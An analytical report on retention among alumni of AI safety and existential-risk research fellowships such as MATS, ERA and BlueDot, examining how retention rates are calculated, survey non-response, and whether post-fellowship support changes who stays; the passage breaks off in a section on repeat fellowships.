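# Why researchers trained in existential risk leave the field, and what support after training can do

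## What the fellowships offer and what counts as leaving

Existential risks are risks of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A small field of research and policy work tries to reduce these risks, including engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Most of its training for newcomers now concerns AI safety, the work of keeping advanced AI systems from causing catastrophes. The usual way into the field is a paid, mentored research fellowship, which typically lasts 8 to 12 weeks. Several hundred people a year now complete one. Some of them are doing something else a year or two later, and the programmes and their funders would like to know how many, why, and whether support after the fellowship would keep more of them in the field.

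### How people come in

Many entrants start in a university AI safety group or with a short introductory course, such as those of BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that teaches AI safety online. Intermediate programmes include SPAR, which pairs people with mentors for part-time remote research, and ARENA, a bootcamp in the engineering skills that technical safety research needs. A commenter on *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* divides programmes into part-time unpaid ones, competitive full-time paid ones, and a few elite ones. Another, under *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised*, recommends taking an introductory course and then applying to the paid fellowships at once, to check whether the intermediate steps are necessary. For most people they probably are, since Pivotal, a London programme, accepts around 3% of applicants and estimates that similar programmes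 accept between 1% and 5%.

The 24 biographies in ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* give a fair idea of who gets in. One fellow had helped run a student committee in Cambridge for a couple of years and had taken ARENA. Another was a machine-learning engineer who came through BlueDot. But the cohort also includes a former AI adviser to the Spanish prime minister's office and someone who spent a decade at Google, so "early-career" often means only that a fellow is early in this field.

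Fellows do a piece of research under supervision. At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), they spend two weeks exploring the subject and then settle on a proposal with their supervisor, according to GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. MATS, the largest programme, promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, and most of its fellows also see a research manager weekly.

When the programme ends, the fellow needs a job, a doctorate, a grant for independent research (research done without an employer) or another fellowship. Pivotal's alumni have gone on to the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests advanced AI models), doctorates at Oxford and Stanford, and a further fellowship at Anthropic (one of the companies that build the most capable models).

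### The main programmes

- MATS, originally ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, works from Berkeley and London. Its winter 2027 fellowship lasts 12 weeks, and MATS's *Summer 2026* puts that cohort at 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In autumn 2026 MATS moved to three cohorts a year.
- ERA, in Cambridge, England, had 24 fellows in summer 2026. Its next fellowship runs for 10 weeks from January 2027.
- GovAI runs three-month fellowships in London and Washington, with about 20 people in each Washington cohort.
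- Pivotal had about 25 fellows for nine weeks in its summer 2026 cohort. Tobias H, one of its organisers, has announced 15 funded weeks for the cohort that starts on 18 January.
- PIBBSS takes about 20 researchers for roughly three months, mostly doctoral students and postdocs from fields such as neuroscience and philosophy. Its current cohort is in Cape Town.
- Talos Network's *Support Talos AI Policy Placements* describes about 50 fellows a year, who go through an eight-week reading group and a week in Brussels. Talos then matches the strongest with paid six-month placements in think tanks, governments and international organisations.

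*Where do AI safety fellows go?*, Christopher Clay's analysis of more than 600 alumni profiles, classes Talos as a programme that puts placements first and the other five as mainly research programmes. Because Talos aims to place people in jobs, it is likely to report many placements, so its figures are a poor standard for judging the other programmes.

### Staying, leaving and the cases in between

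A placement is a first job or funded position after a programme. The retention rate is the share of alumni working in the field at a stated time after the programme ended. Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni moved into relevant roles between 2022 and 2025. This is a placement figure because, as worded, it includes anyone who took such a role in 2023 and quit in 2024.

Leaving the field means no longer doing research, policy or support work aimed at reducing existential risk, whatever the reason. In 2024 MATS asked the alumni of its first four programmes what they were doing, and several of the answers are hard to classify under this definition.

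One respondent was a postdoc working on other topics who continued to "think about alignment research" in spare time (alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend). Leaving is better judged by the work that fills a person's working week, and by that rule the postdoc has left, though perhaps not for good. Counting any safety work at all as staying seems too generous, since almost nobody who has spent three months on the subject stops thinking about it. A doctoral student at Imperial College who was trying to turn a MATS idea into a thesis has not left, although the student and the postdoc would both appear as academics on a professional profile.

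Another respondent, who believed good policy could matter a great deal for safety, worked on AI policy in the US government mainly to build experience. Whether a government job counts as work aimed at reducing existential risk depends on the tasks, not the person's intentions. Drafting rules for the most dangerous AI systems counts, but helping a ministry buy chatbots does not. Outsiders usually know only the job title. GovAI, for example, lists the US Senate among its alumni's destinations in 2025, but a job in a Senate office could involve either kind of work.

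A safety researcher at a frontier AI company (one that builds the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind) counts as having stayed, because the work is meant to reduce the risk. Some people in the field disagree, since the company is also building the systems they worry about. Alumni on company safety teams generally told MATS that they worked on alignment or control, but some also ticked the box for AI capabilities, which means making the systems more powerful. The least bad solution is to count these researchers as staying but report them on a separate line, so that readers who disagree can subtract them.

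The remaining case is the person between grants. One MATS alumnus had been applying for safety jobs "for years now" and found short-term grants too stressful to live on. It seems reasonable to count such a person as still in the field during a month without a grant if the research or the job search continues, and as having left once other work takes over. This choice matters because 29% of the respondents described themselves as independent researchers, and many independent researchers live from one grant to the next.

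Even when the rules for what counts as leaving are settled, information about where alumni work goes out of date. ERA's *Alumni outcomes* profiles a 2023 fellow who now works on AI governance at Microsoft, but further down the page it still lists her at GovAI, her previous employer.

### One programme, nine retention rates

The choice of denominator can change a retention rate more than most real differences between programmes do. In an invented example, a fellowship has 100 alumni. Two years later, 50 of them answer a survey. Of these, 36 work in the field, 8 are studying for a degree and 6 do something else. The organisers then look up the other 50 online and find 30, of whom 12 work in the field, 8 are studying and 10 do something else. They cannot find the remaining 20.

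| Who is in the denominator | Students count as having left | Students dropped from the count | Students count as staying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those who answered (50) | 72% | 86% | 88% |
| Those traced in any way (80) | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| All alumni (100) | 48% | 57% | 64% |

The same people in the same jobs produce retention rates from 48% to 88% in this table, depending on how the rate is calculated. The bottom row gives the minimum because it counts all 20 missing people as having left, and some of them surely have not. The top row takes the least work to produce and usually gives the most favorable rate.

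Many fellows are students, so how they are classified affects any count of who leaves. In the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, 48% of the scholars were working towards a bachelor's, master's or doctoral degree. Many such people return to a course they had interrupted, which is weak evidence of whether they intend to leave the field. It is probably fairest to count a doctorate on a safety topic as staying and to leave undergraduates out until they graduate, but this requires knowing more about each person than a survey checkbox records.

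The gap between the first and second rows of the table comes from non-response bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who don't. People who have left the field have less reason to answer an email from their old fellowship, so surveys probably overstate retention, but the size of the error can't be determined from the survey alone. For example, in the 2024 MATS survey, which had a 46% response rate, one of the 72 respondents (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities. Two more alumni in that category replied late, in September. Including them would have nearly tripled the figure, to 3 of 74 (4.1%). MATS reasonably left them out because several other late replies were also missing and counting only these two would have been misleading.

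Retention rates also depend on when they are measured. MATS offers an extension of 6 to 12 months of funded research after the main programme, and in its call for summer 2026 it reported that about 75% of fellows continue into it. A retention rate taken six months after the fellowship therefore largely measures who is on the extension. Pooling cohorts makes this problem harder to see but doesn't remove it. In the same call, MATS cited 446 fellows and said that about 80% of alumni were working directly in AI safety or security. In its call for winter 2027, it cited 631 alumni and gave the share as 75% of those who graduated before 2026. The later figure is more informative because it excludes the newest graduates, many of whom would still be funded by MATS. The two figures are not enough to determine whether the five-point difference reflects departures, the new cut-off or rounding.

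### What support adds

Suppose all these problems were solved and a programme knew its retention rate exactly. It would still not know whether anything it did after the fellowship had helped. Follow-up support means whatever a programme or funder offers alumni to help them continue, such as money, advice, office space or contact with other researchers. Its counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it:

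effect = P(stay with support) − P(stay without support)

where P is the probability that a given fellow is still in the field at the chosen date.

Suppose two programmes each offer every fellow six more months of funding, at $50,000 per fellow. The first is famous and picks people whom employers already want. With the extra funding, 85% of its fellows stay, but 80% would have stayed anyway, so for every 100 fellows it spends $5 million to keep five more people, or $1 million each. The second recruits from further afield. With the funding, 60% of its fellows stay, compared with 30% without it, so the same $5 million keeps 30 more people, at about $167,000 each. A funder who ranked the programmes by retention rate would choose the first, even though the second keeps six times as many additional people for the same money.

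Only the second term is hard to estimate, because nobody can observe the same fellow both with and without support. Comparing fellows who received an extension with those who did not doesn't solve this, because MATS gives extensions to fellows who have shown strong research potential, and they are more likely to stay anyway. A fair number of MATS's winter 2023–24 scholars were also evidently on their way into the field already, so it isn't safe to assume that everyone would leave without support. When MATS asked them what they might have done that winter without the programme, 24% of answers included independent alignment research without a mentor, 13% included the same with a mentor, and 21% included a job at a technology company outside alignment. Scholars could choose several options, so these shares can't be added together.

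The formula also leaves out the person who would otherwise have got a fellow's post. A reader of Talos's appeal for funds asked whether its fellows do more to reduce the risk than this "counterfactual hire". If a think tank has one opening and two good candidates, keeping a particular fellow in the field may mostly change which of them gets the job.

### Which departures are losses

Training is expensive. For winter 2027, MATS advertises a stipend of $19,200 and $24,000 of computing per fellow, a total of $43,200 before housing, food, travel and the time of mentors and staff. Fellows on technical tracks can use up to twice as much computing. ERA pays a stipend of £10,000 for its ten weeks. If a fellow leaves the field soon afterwards, the money has bought little beyond any research produced during the programme.

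The loss of future mentors may be worse. MATS's *Summer 2022* records 31 fellows and 7 mentors in the first full-scale cohort. The programme has since needed many times as many mentors, and some of them are its own former fellows. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic, and has since mentored a number of SPAR and MATS cohorts, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, an especially active mentor, has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. Few alumni will mentor on that scale, but when one leaves in their second year, the field can still lose several people they would have trained in their fifth.

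Other departures are good outcomes, because a fellowship is also a trial, and some fellows should find that the work doesn't suit them. *Fellowship (Winter 2026)*, a listing for an ERA programme, gives "testing your fit for a certain career path" as one of its purposes. One MATS respondent called the experience slightly negative and felt they didn't belong in the field, but wondered whether this was "maybe a realization for the better". Somebody who learns in ten weeks that research doesn't suit them avoids several unhappy years and leaves a scarce post for someone else. It is worth spending money to prevent departures only among people who were good at the work, wanted to continue, and could not find a way to be paid for it.

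## The Cambridge ERA fellowship and its expectation that some fellows would leave

Nandini Shiralkar founded the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) in 2021, while she was an engineering student at the university. In 2022 CERI offered ten-week research fellowships in Cambridge on any subject directly relevant to existential risk, with a £5,600 stipend and free accommodation. According to Will Aldred's *Miscellaneous & Meta X-Risk Overview* (2022), fellows could work on AI safety, biosecurity, nuclear risk or extreme climate change, or join a fifth stream for projects that didn't fit the other four.

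In 2023 the initiative became the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA) and shortened the fellowship to eight weeks. The fellowship still covered the same range of risks and had a research manager for each area. More than 600 people applied for about 30 places. ERA said that some of the fellows it accepted had never engaged explicitly with existential risk before.

### What ERA assumed about its fellows

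That summer Shiralkar and two colleagues, Tilman Räuker and Moritz von Knebel, published a theory of change, which is an account of how a programme's activities should lead to its goal. ERA set out eight assumptions and its confidence in each. It had high confidence, for example, that fellows would be keen to learn and that networking would lead to collaboration. It had low confidence in only one assumption, that fellows would stay engaged in existential risk research afterwards.

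In a footnote, the three explained that "low" reflected a lack of evidence more than doubt about the assumption. But they did expect some fellows to leave, since some had come partly to test their fit. ERA said it respected that only a subset would make existential risk their main focus, but it did not know how large that subset would be.

ERA's best guess, based on personal contact and "rough googling", was that about 80% of earlier fellows were still doing relevant work, including community building as well as research, and about 60% were doing direct research. ERA was open about its method, but the figures are weak evidence. In *Introducing the Insights of an ERA Forum Sequence* (2023), Shiralkar expected the total number of fellows to pass 60 by the end of that summer. About 30 of those belonged to the 2023 cohort, so the guesses cover roughly 30 people, and reclassifying one person would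 change either figure by about three percentage points.

ERA also noted that most alumni were still studying for degrees. If more than half were students and 80% did relevant work, at least 30% of alumni were doing both. Some may have been writing dissertations on the subject or helping to run student groups. Nobody could have known in 2023 how many of them would stay in the field once they graduated and needed a salary.

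### Causes outside the programme

ERA's theory of change also included a table of five ways the fellowship could fail. One, which ERA rated a moderate risk, was "dissociation" from existential risk research after the programme. ERA defined this as fellows moving away from the research because the programme itself had given them a negative view of it, and thought this would mostly result from other failures, such as poor training or too few contacts. But the factors it listed beside that definition were individual career paths, the job market, shifts in funding, personal circumstances, changing interests and other opportunities.

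ERA's definition of failure doesn't fit most of the listed causes of leaving. Of these causes, only changing interests could easily result from a bad fellowship. A fellow whose grant application fails, or whose partner finds a job in another country, can leave the field while still thinking well of the fellowship, and ERA's definition doesn't count this as a failure. Many fellows could therefore have already left when ERA reported that it had seen no evidence of its failure conditions occurring.

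ERA's remedy was to keep in regular contact with alumni, offer them resources, and encourage them to join research projects or discussions. This might well help someone whose interest is fading, but it does much less for someone who wants to continue and can't find a paid post, unless whoever gets in touch can also offer a job or funding.

Such contacts gave Sarah Weiler a way to do some nuclear research, but her main job was elsewhere. She had worked on nuclear risk at CERI, and staff from two research organisations later invited her to join a project on reducing it. She told ERA that this would have been very unlikely without the fellowship. By then she was a data scientist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, working on conflicts outside the EU and on early warning systems.

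Helping fellows find jobs is probably more useful than staying in touch with them. Von Knebel, who managed the AI governance fellows in 2023, later commented on ERA's 2024 announcement that helping some of them find roles might easily have been the most impactful thing he had done there. This is one manager's opinion of his own work, but job help fits the causes ERA lists better than the official remedy of staying in touch.

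The 2023 programme was weakest in this respect. ERA had planned to move from research skills towards networking as the summer went on, but reported in its retrospective that the shift "didn't really occur". Fellows wanted the last weeks for their projects, and August is a bad month for events. They visited a few organisations and made contacts through their mentors, but most of the events planned to introduce them to other researchers never took place.

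### What result would count as failure?

Shiralkar, Räuker and von Knebel called a further difficulty the "Outcome Interpretation Dilemma". They asked how ERA can tell whether the programme works or whether it is "simply rationalising all positive outcomes" if it counts both fellows who stay and fellows who leave for other valuable work as successes. They left the question open.

ERA's objectives were already in some tension. It expected that letting fellows test their fit would make a long-term commitment more likely, but some people who test their fit will decide to do something else. People also may not learn much about their fit from a short placement. In a footnote, ERA mentioned a 2004 study by Callanan and Benzing, which found that completing an internship was linked to finding a career-oriented job but not to greater confidence that the job was a good fit. ERA thought the finding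 might not apply in other settings.

It would be easy to conclude that such a programme can't be judged by departures at all.

But a programme can decide before a cohort starts which results will count against it. At the end of the fellowship, it would record whether each fellow wants to continue in the field and whether their mentor thinks they should. Two years later, it would calculate the retention rate only for fellows where both answers were yes. If the rate fell below a figure published in advance, say 70%, the programme would have failed by its own standard.

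Suppose two cohorts each have 30 fellows, 20 of whom get a yes on both questions. The first cohort keeps 16 of those 20 and 2 of the other 10. The second keeps 10 of the 20 and 8 of the other 10. Both retain 60% overall, but the first has kept 80% of the people it most wanted to keep and the second only 50%. The second programme would have to report a failure that the overall rate would not show.

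Mentors could distort this measure by saying yes only to fellows who already had a job lined up, so the programme would need to publish the number of yeses as well. The measure also can't show whether the fellowship caused anyone to stay. For that, ERA would need a comparison group, which it could draw from the applicants it rejected. More than 600 people applied for about 30 places, so some of those rejected must have been nearly as good as those accepted. Finding out what the 30 strongest rejected applicants were doing two years later would take a few days.

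### From several risks to AI

In 2024 ERA limited the fellowship to AI safety and governance. In the announcement, ERA described AI as an "increasingly capable emerging technology", and von Knebel, who had left by then, asked in the comments what had changed since 2023, when this was already true. ERA replied that Cambridge had strong AI research groups nearby, which made mentors easier to find, and that its AI alumni had done especially well. As evidence, it noted that four of the six fellows in its published alumni stories had continued with AI safety projects. It also thought that early-career researchers could make a difference more easily in AI than in established fields such as nuclear risk or climate change.

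The alumni stories are poor evidence for this. ERA chose the six itself and warned readers not to treat them as a representative sample. Von Knebel added that there were more AI fellows, that as far as he remembered they were considerably more senior on average, and that more jobs had been opening in AI. A former research manager for climate change pointed out that the programme had only ever had seven climate fellows, five of them in 2023, and that only about three had been free to take a job for more than three months.

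The argument about junior jobs is stronger, and the climate manager mostly accepted it. But plentiful jobs also make it more likely that people would have entered the field without the fellowship, and the manager knew of a few rejected applicants who had done something like this. Fellows on other risks tended to come from backgrounds less connected with existential risk, so ERA may have changed their careers more. The manager thought the jobs argument favoured the switch on balance, but was not at all sure. Either way, a high retention rate among AI fellows could be due more to the AI job market than to ERA.

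People interested in other risks had to look for other programmes. ERA referred them to a summer fellowship at the University of Chicago, and a commenter mentioned CHERI, a Swiss programme. The change came at a bad time for nuclear researchers, because their field had recently lost a major funder.

Some of the people who had trained on other risks moved into AI. According to the climate manager, 75% of the 2022 fellows in one of the other areas had jobs or doctoral offers on AI risk by 2024. The cohort was small, so this may mean three people out of four. ERA's alumni page now lists Oscar Delaney, who managed its biosecurity fellows in 2023, at the Institute for AI Policy & Strategy. All these people have stayed in the field as defined here, but a biosecurity group that hoped to hire them has still lost them. The retention rate for existential risk as a whole can therefore hold steady while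 one of the smaller areas loses its researchers.

ERA has since partly resumed its work on biological risk. Its *Announcing the AIxBiosecurity Research Fellowship* describes an eight-week programme, run with the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub, on biological risks that advances in AI make worse. ERA does not currently list nuclear risk or climate change among its focus areas, so Ximena, a fellow who in 2023 hoped for a career reducing catastrophic climate risk, would have no obvious programme to return to.

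The AI work has attracted more money. Open Philanthropy granted £661,720 for the older, broader fellowship (*Existential Risks Alliance Cambridge Fellowship*) and £1,876,458 for two fellowships on AI risk and a conference (*ERA AI Fellowships 2025*). ERA now runs at least five programmes a year, according to its *Careers* page.

### The alumni page and the missing evaluation

ERA's alumni page names 27 people and says that ERA has supported more than 200 fellows. Those 27 are at most 13.5% of fellows, but this isn't a retention rate, because ERA chose them for their work on risks from frontier AI and describes them as only some of the alumni who do such work. The list doesn't show how many of the other 170 or more stayed in the field.

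The list is still useful to an applicant who wants to know what careers are possible. It includes four people at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute and two at RAND, an American research organisation, but nobody at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Three of the six fellows from the 2023 alumni stories are on it. Weiler and Ximena are not, and neither is Charlie Harrison, who studied protests against AI and told ERA he was unsure whether he would continue in the area. These three may not all have left the field, since the page omits anyone who works on another risk and an unknown number of people who work on AI.

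In September 2025, ERA's *Join the Team* reported that ERA had supported over 120 researchers through its fellowship and conferences. If that figure is comparable to the total of 200, a large share of the 200 arrived later and have had little time to leave.

A proper evaluation would settle much of this, and ERA planned one. In July 2023 Shiralkar listed an impact evaluation among the posts that the team intended to publish by the end of September, but it isn't among the six posts in the ERA series. In the last post, the alumni stories, ERA said that it was conducting the evaluation in-house and "might publish it in the future". It does not appear to have done so. In the 2025 hiring document, ERA claimed "high counterfactual impact" on the careers of the people it had supported, but the new programme manager's tasks included developing a way to measure the programme's effectiveness.

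*Do AI safety talent programmes work* reviewed 17 programmes, including ERA, and reported that none had published a comparison group, followed up its rejected applicants, or fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. The only retention estimates ERA has published still seem to be the guesses of 80% and 60%, made in 2023 about some 30 people.

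## How many MATS and BlueDot alumni stay in AI safety

MATS and BlueDot have both tried to find out what became of their alumni, and each had far more people to follow than ERA did. MATS surveyed its alumni, but fewer than half answered. BlueDot looked up everyone it had accepted onto one of its courses.

### The 2024 MATS survey

In early to mid 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes (winter 2021–22 to summer 2023), and 72 people, or 46% of those alumni, completed the survey. MATS reported that 49% of respondents, about 35 people, were working or interning on AI alignment or control (ways of using an AI system safely even if its aims are bad). Another 29%, about 21 people, were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups made up 78% of respondents, or about 56 people.

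These numbers are out of date, since MATS has grown several times over. They also combine alumni of the first programme, who had been out for about two years, with alumni from summer 2023, who had been out for less than one. An internship counted the same as a permanent job.

The other 16 respondents had not necessarily left. One was working on AI capabilities, but the rest could include people in policy, in graduate school or running student groups, and some of them would count as staying if the definition covered more than research. The categories were also imprecise. Three alumni eventually ticked the capabilities box, and MATS quotes one of them who worked on "AI safety-boosting startups". So 78% may be a little low for the people who answered, even if it is too high for alumni as a whole.

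The survey's questions about job hunting don't separate out the group that matters most here, the people who applied for jobs and were rejected early. Since the fellowship, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, which is at most 25 people. The other 46% of respondents include both people who were rejected early and people who never applied, though those who were rejected are surely more likely to give up.

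MATS also asked what support would help. Connections to research collaborators were chosen by 46% of respondents, and job recommendations by 39%. MATS had already worked on both. By the time it published the results, it had held career fairs during its four most recent programmes. In the survey, 63% of respondents had met a collaborator through MATS, and the median fellow from summer 2023 had met six potential ones. Apparently, these contacts don't always lead to later collaborations. But most of the people who asked for this help were still in the field. Those who had left might have named something else, such as a salary.

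A few alumni expressed doubts in their written comments. The alumnus who had spent years applying for safety jobs had begun to wonder whether the field would be worse off without them. Another planned to finish a project and then decide whether to leave technical research for something like grantmaking, still within the field. A third had gone into technical research because of MATS and put the chance that this was a good thing at under 70%. The respondent who felt out of place in the field wrote that the programme had "slowed down my interest and involvement", though not all of this was MATS's fault.

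MATS picked these comments for quotation, so they can't show how common such doubts were.

### The 85 people who did not answer

If 72 people were 46% of the alumni, there were about 157 alumni, and 85 of them did not reply. The true retention rate depends on what those 85 were doing. Let *q* be the share of them who were still in the field. Then:

retention rate = 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × *q*

The first term comes from the survey, and nobody outside MATS can observe *q*.

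| Assumption about the 85 | Number of them in the field | Retention rate for all 157 |
|---|---|---|
| None stayed | 0 | 36% |
| They stayed at half the respondents' rate | 33 | 57% |
| They stayed at the same rate | 66 | 78% |
| All stayed | 85 | 90% |

The gap between the lowest and highest figures is 54 percentage points, which is the share of alumni who did not reply. It does not depend on what the respondents said. To narrow the gap to 10 points, MATS would have needed answers from 90% of its alumni, or another way of tracing them.

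The two extremes are not believable, because some of the 85 non-respondents must have left the field and others must have been too busy with safety research to answer the survey. The 57% figure is only an illustration, because it assumes that non-respondents stayed at half the rate of respondents, and the choice of half rather than two thirds is arbitrary. Still, the truth for these cohorts probably lies between the two middle rows, so most alumni were still in the field up to two years after the fellowship.

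The table counts all 16 unclear or departed respondents as having left. If all of them except the one working in capabilities had stayed, both ends of the range would rise by almost ten points, to 45% and 99%.

### What the 80% claim covers

Since 2025 MATS has advertised a higher figure, in several versions. Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS, made the strongest claim in January 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that 80% of 446 fellows had gone on to "permanent jobs in AI safety", then added that some of these were independent researchers living on grants and that about 98% had work of some kind. A six-month grant isn't a permanent job, so the 80% is better understood as the share doing safety work, with or without an employer.

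The 80% figure describes fewer than 350 people, not 446. In its call for the ninth programme, MATS applied the figure only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. Eric Dhan, who works in operations at MATS, used the same cut-off when he announced the summer 2026 programme. The cut-off excludes the 98 fellows in the cohort before the ninth programme, as well as the winter 2024–25 cohort, which also finished too late. Another MATS notice for the summer 2026 programme omits the cut-off, which gives the impression that the figure covers all alumni.

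The cut-off keeps out the 75 of those 98 fellows who were continuing into the extension.

It also makes the 80% easier to compare with the newer figure of 75% for alumni who graduated before 2026, since each leaves out roughly the most recent year. The newer group adds the 2025 graduates, who make up less than half of it. If the share of older alumni in the field stayed at 80%, fewer than about 70% of the 2025 graduates were in the field when MATS made the later count. Otherwise, some of the older alumni had left by then. Part of the drop may be due to rounding or a change of definition, because MATS used to write "AI safety/security" and now writes "AI alignment, transparency, and security". A table by cohort would show what caused the drop.

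MATS doesn't explain in any of these notices how it counted. In the discussion under the 2024 survey, a reader asked how many alumni worked at AI companies. MATS replied that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, mostly from public information, and would share the results. If the 80% comes from that search, it is better evidence than the survey, because it doesn't depend on alumni answering an email. MATS also reports that more than 200 of the alumni it counts work at places like Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and RAND, and an outsider could check many of those.

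The two sources are hard to reconcile unless the later count defines AI safety work more broadly. Under the same definition, for 80% of the 157 early alumni to have been in the field in 2024, 82% of non-respondents would have had to stay, compared with 78% of respondents. That seems unlikely. But if the later count uses a broader definition that includes all 15 unclear respondents, only 64% of non-respondents would have had to stay. The 80% figure is therefore plausible for a broad definition of AI safety work and probably too high for a narrow one.

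MATS has not yet published the promised results. In a 2026 comment on *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Kidd pointed critics to the 2024 survey and said an updated analysis was in progress. He also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times and kept the investigations private.

One more survey, in the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents, but the summary by MATS contradicts itself. In the text, 50% to just over 80% of respondents work at AI safety organisations, depending on the cohort, but in the table the range is 83% to 100%. The table also puts all 18 respondents from one recent cohort at frontier AI companies, which is hard to believe. Until MATS corrects the summary, the survey can't be used to check the 80%.

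### BlueDot's before-and-after count

BlueDot's 2022 AI alignment course was a much lighter commitment than a fellowship. Its organisers, then at a group called EA Cambridge, received 450 applications and accepted 342 people, at a cost of £440 each. BlueDot later judged from the application forms, which asked for a CV and career plans, that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety when accepted.

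About two years later, BlueDot searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for all 342, and it also sent a survey in January 2024. It found that 123 were working roughly full-time on AI safety. BlueDot gives this as 37%, although 123 out of 342 is 36%.

The denominator of 342 is unusually broad. The organisers had no reliable attendance record in 2022, so it includes people who never turned up or who quit after a week. BlueDot would almost certainly have got a higher figure by counting only people who finished the course or answered the survey. Its staff looked up their own alumni for signs of "AI safety-motivated work", and they could have judged these generously. They will also have missed people whose profiles were out of date or who had none.

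Most of BlueDot's participants had never been in the field and so could not leave it, which means that the gap between its 36% and MATS's 80% does not show that BlueDot loses more people. The 36% is the share of participants who had entered the field and were still in it when they were counted. It does not distinguish someone who took a safety job in 2022 and quit in 2023 from someone who never entered the field.

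BlueDot could have measured retention only for the 18 people who had started out in the field. It subtracted 18 from 123 and described the other 105 as newcomers, which is correct only if all 18 had stayed. BlueDot doesn't say whether they did.

### Why the rise is not the effect of the course

Some of the increase from 18 people to 123 would have happened without any course. Students in 2022 could hardly have been working full-time on AI safety, and many had graduated two years later. The field was also growing by about 25% a year, according to an estimate Kidd cited in The Cognitive Revolution interview, so there were more jobs. And people who apply for a course on AI alignment are already interested in the subject.

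BlueDot's own breakdown supports this last point. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had written in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had at least tentative plans to do so. BlueDot claims only to have helped these people enter the field sooner or do better work. The other 20 had intended to do something else or had no plans, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be in the field without the course.

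The course cost about £150,000, or roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 newcomers and £7,500 for each of the 20. Even the higher figure is well below the cost of a fellowship. But 20 is a guess that could be too high or too low. Some of those people might have changed their minds anyway when AI became front-page news, and some of the other 85 might have given up on their plans without encouragement.

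To better estimate the course's effect, BlueDot would have to subtract the rise among similar people who did not take it. BlueDot turned down 108 applicants in 2022 and could have looked them up in the same way. As a made-up example, suppose the share of them working on AI safety rose by 20 percentage points over the same two years. The share rose by 31 points among participants, so the course would account for at most about 11 points, or 37 people. Even that might be too high, because BlueDot presumably accepted the more promising applicants.

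BlueDot's newer figures are less useful than its old ones. On its home page, BlueDot now claims more than 10,000 alumni and says that 25% of graduates "land impactful roles within six months". *Do AI safety talent programmes work* points out that BlueDot gives no definition of an impactful role, no denominator and no method. A quarter of 10,000 would be 2,500 people, and Kidd puts the whole field of AI safety at the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. Many of these roles may be outside the field, or the 25% may apply to a much smaller group than all alumni. Both seem much more likely than BlueDot's alumni filling most of the field. The courses now include biosecurity, and the 25% might also include people who already worked in AI safety and changed jobs after a course.

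### Whether the people who stayed needed MATS

The same problem applies to MATS, which has no "before" figure to subtract. In the 2024 survey, 30% of respondents would have taken part for no stipend at all. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* calls this possibly the survey's most significant finding, because people that motivated were the most likely to enter alignment research anyway. On this view, MATS may be mistaking the effect of selecting fellows well for the effect of training them.

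This argument has some merit, but willingness to work unpaid is weak evidence on its own. An unpaid fellow would still have had a mentor, an office and colleagues, which a motivated person may not be able to get elsewhere. Kidd has argued that many applicants MATS rejects are very capable researchers or engineers who can't find better options. If so, even motivated and talented people can't always find this support on their own.

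Kidd also says that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into safety careers faster, and that it does not need to be the reason they are hired. This is a fair defence, but it makes the retention rate nearly irrelevant to whether MATS works. A programme that brought everyone's first safety job forward by a year could have the same 80% retention rate as one that had no effect. The better measure would be the time from application to first safety job, compared between participants and rejected applicants.

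The effect of training is clearest among alumni who founded organisations. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, a London safety organisation, because the founders got to know one another's work there before committing to anything. The founder of Timaeus, another research group, was more cautious, telling MATS in the survey that something like Timaeus's research agenda would probably have come about anyway, but more than a year later. These are the founders' own opinions, but they have a concrete reason for them, and creating an organisation that hires ten people matters more than adding one person to a retention rate.

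For everyone else, *Do AI safety talent programmes work* proposes a regression discontinuity design, a more rigorous form of the comparison with rejected applicants that ERA could have made. It compares how many applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off work full-time on AI safety 18 months later with how many who scored just below it do. The design needs many people close to the cut-off, so several programmes would probably have to pool their applicants.

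About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 got offers. Its mentors rank their own applicants, so there is no single cut-off, but MATS could compare the last people each mentor accepted with the first ones on the waiting list. In the discussion, Kidd objected to a randomised trial, arguing that mentors volunteer their time and insist on choosing their fellows, and that no cohort can be wasted when advanced AI is perhaps a few years away. Neither objection applies to looking up people MATS has already turned down.

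An organiser of another programme objected, more convincingly, that the comparison would measure the effect on borderline applicants, while programmes exist mainly for the few best people in each cohort. That is true, although the best people are also the most likely to have found a job without help. Borderline applicants are the right group to study when a funder is deciding whether to pay for ten more places.

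A comparison like this still wouldn't explain why alumni leave. If 75% of the alumni who graduated before 2026 are in the field, roughly 110 are not, and MATS has published almost nothing about why.

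## Repeat fellowships and the shortage of junior posts

Some fellows probably leave because nobody offers them a job. Programmes seldom publish how many of their alumni looked for a post and failed to find one, but a fellow who enrols in a second fellowship instead usually leaves a record of it online. Christopher Clay checked the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former participants in nine programmes to see which other fellowships they listed. The nine were the six main programmes, the research group Apart, the Institute for AI Policy & Strategy (IAPS), and Tarbell, which trains journalists who cover AI.

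### Who does a second fellowship

Clay found that 139 of the 647 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty (12.4%) had done one before and 72 (11.1%) did one afterwards. These add up to 152, so at least 13 people did both.

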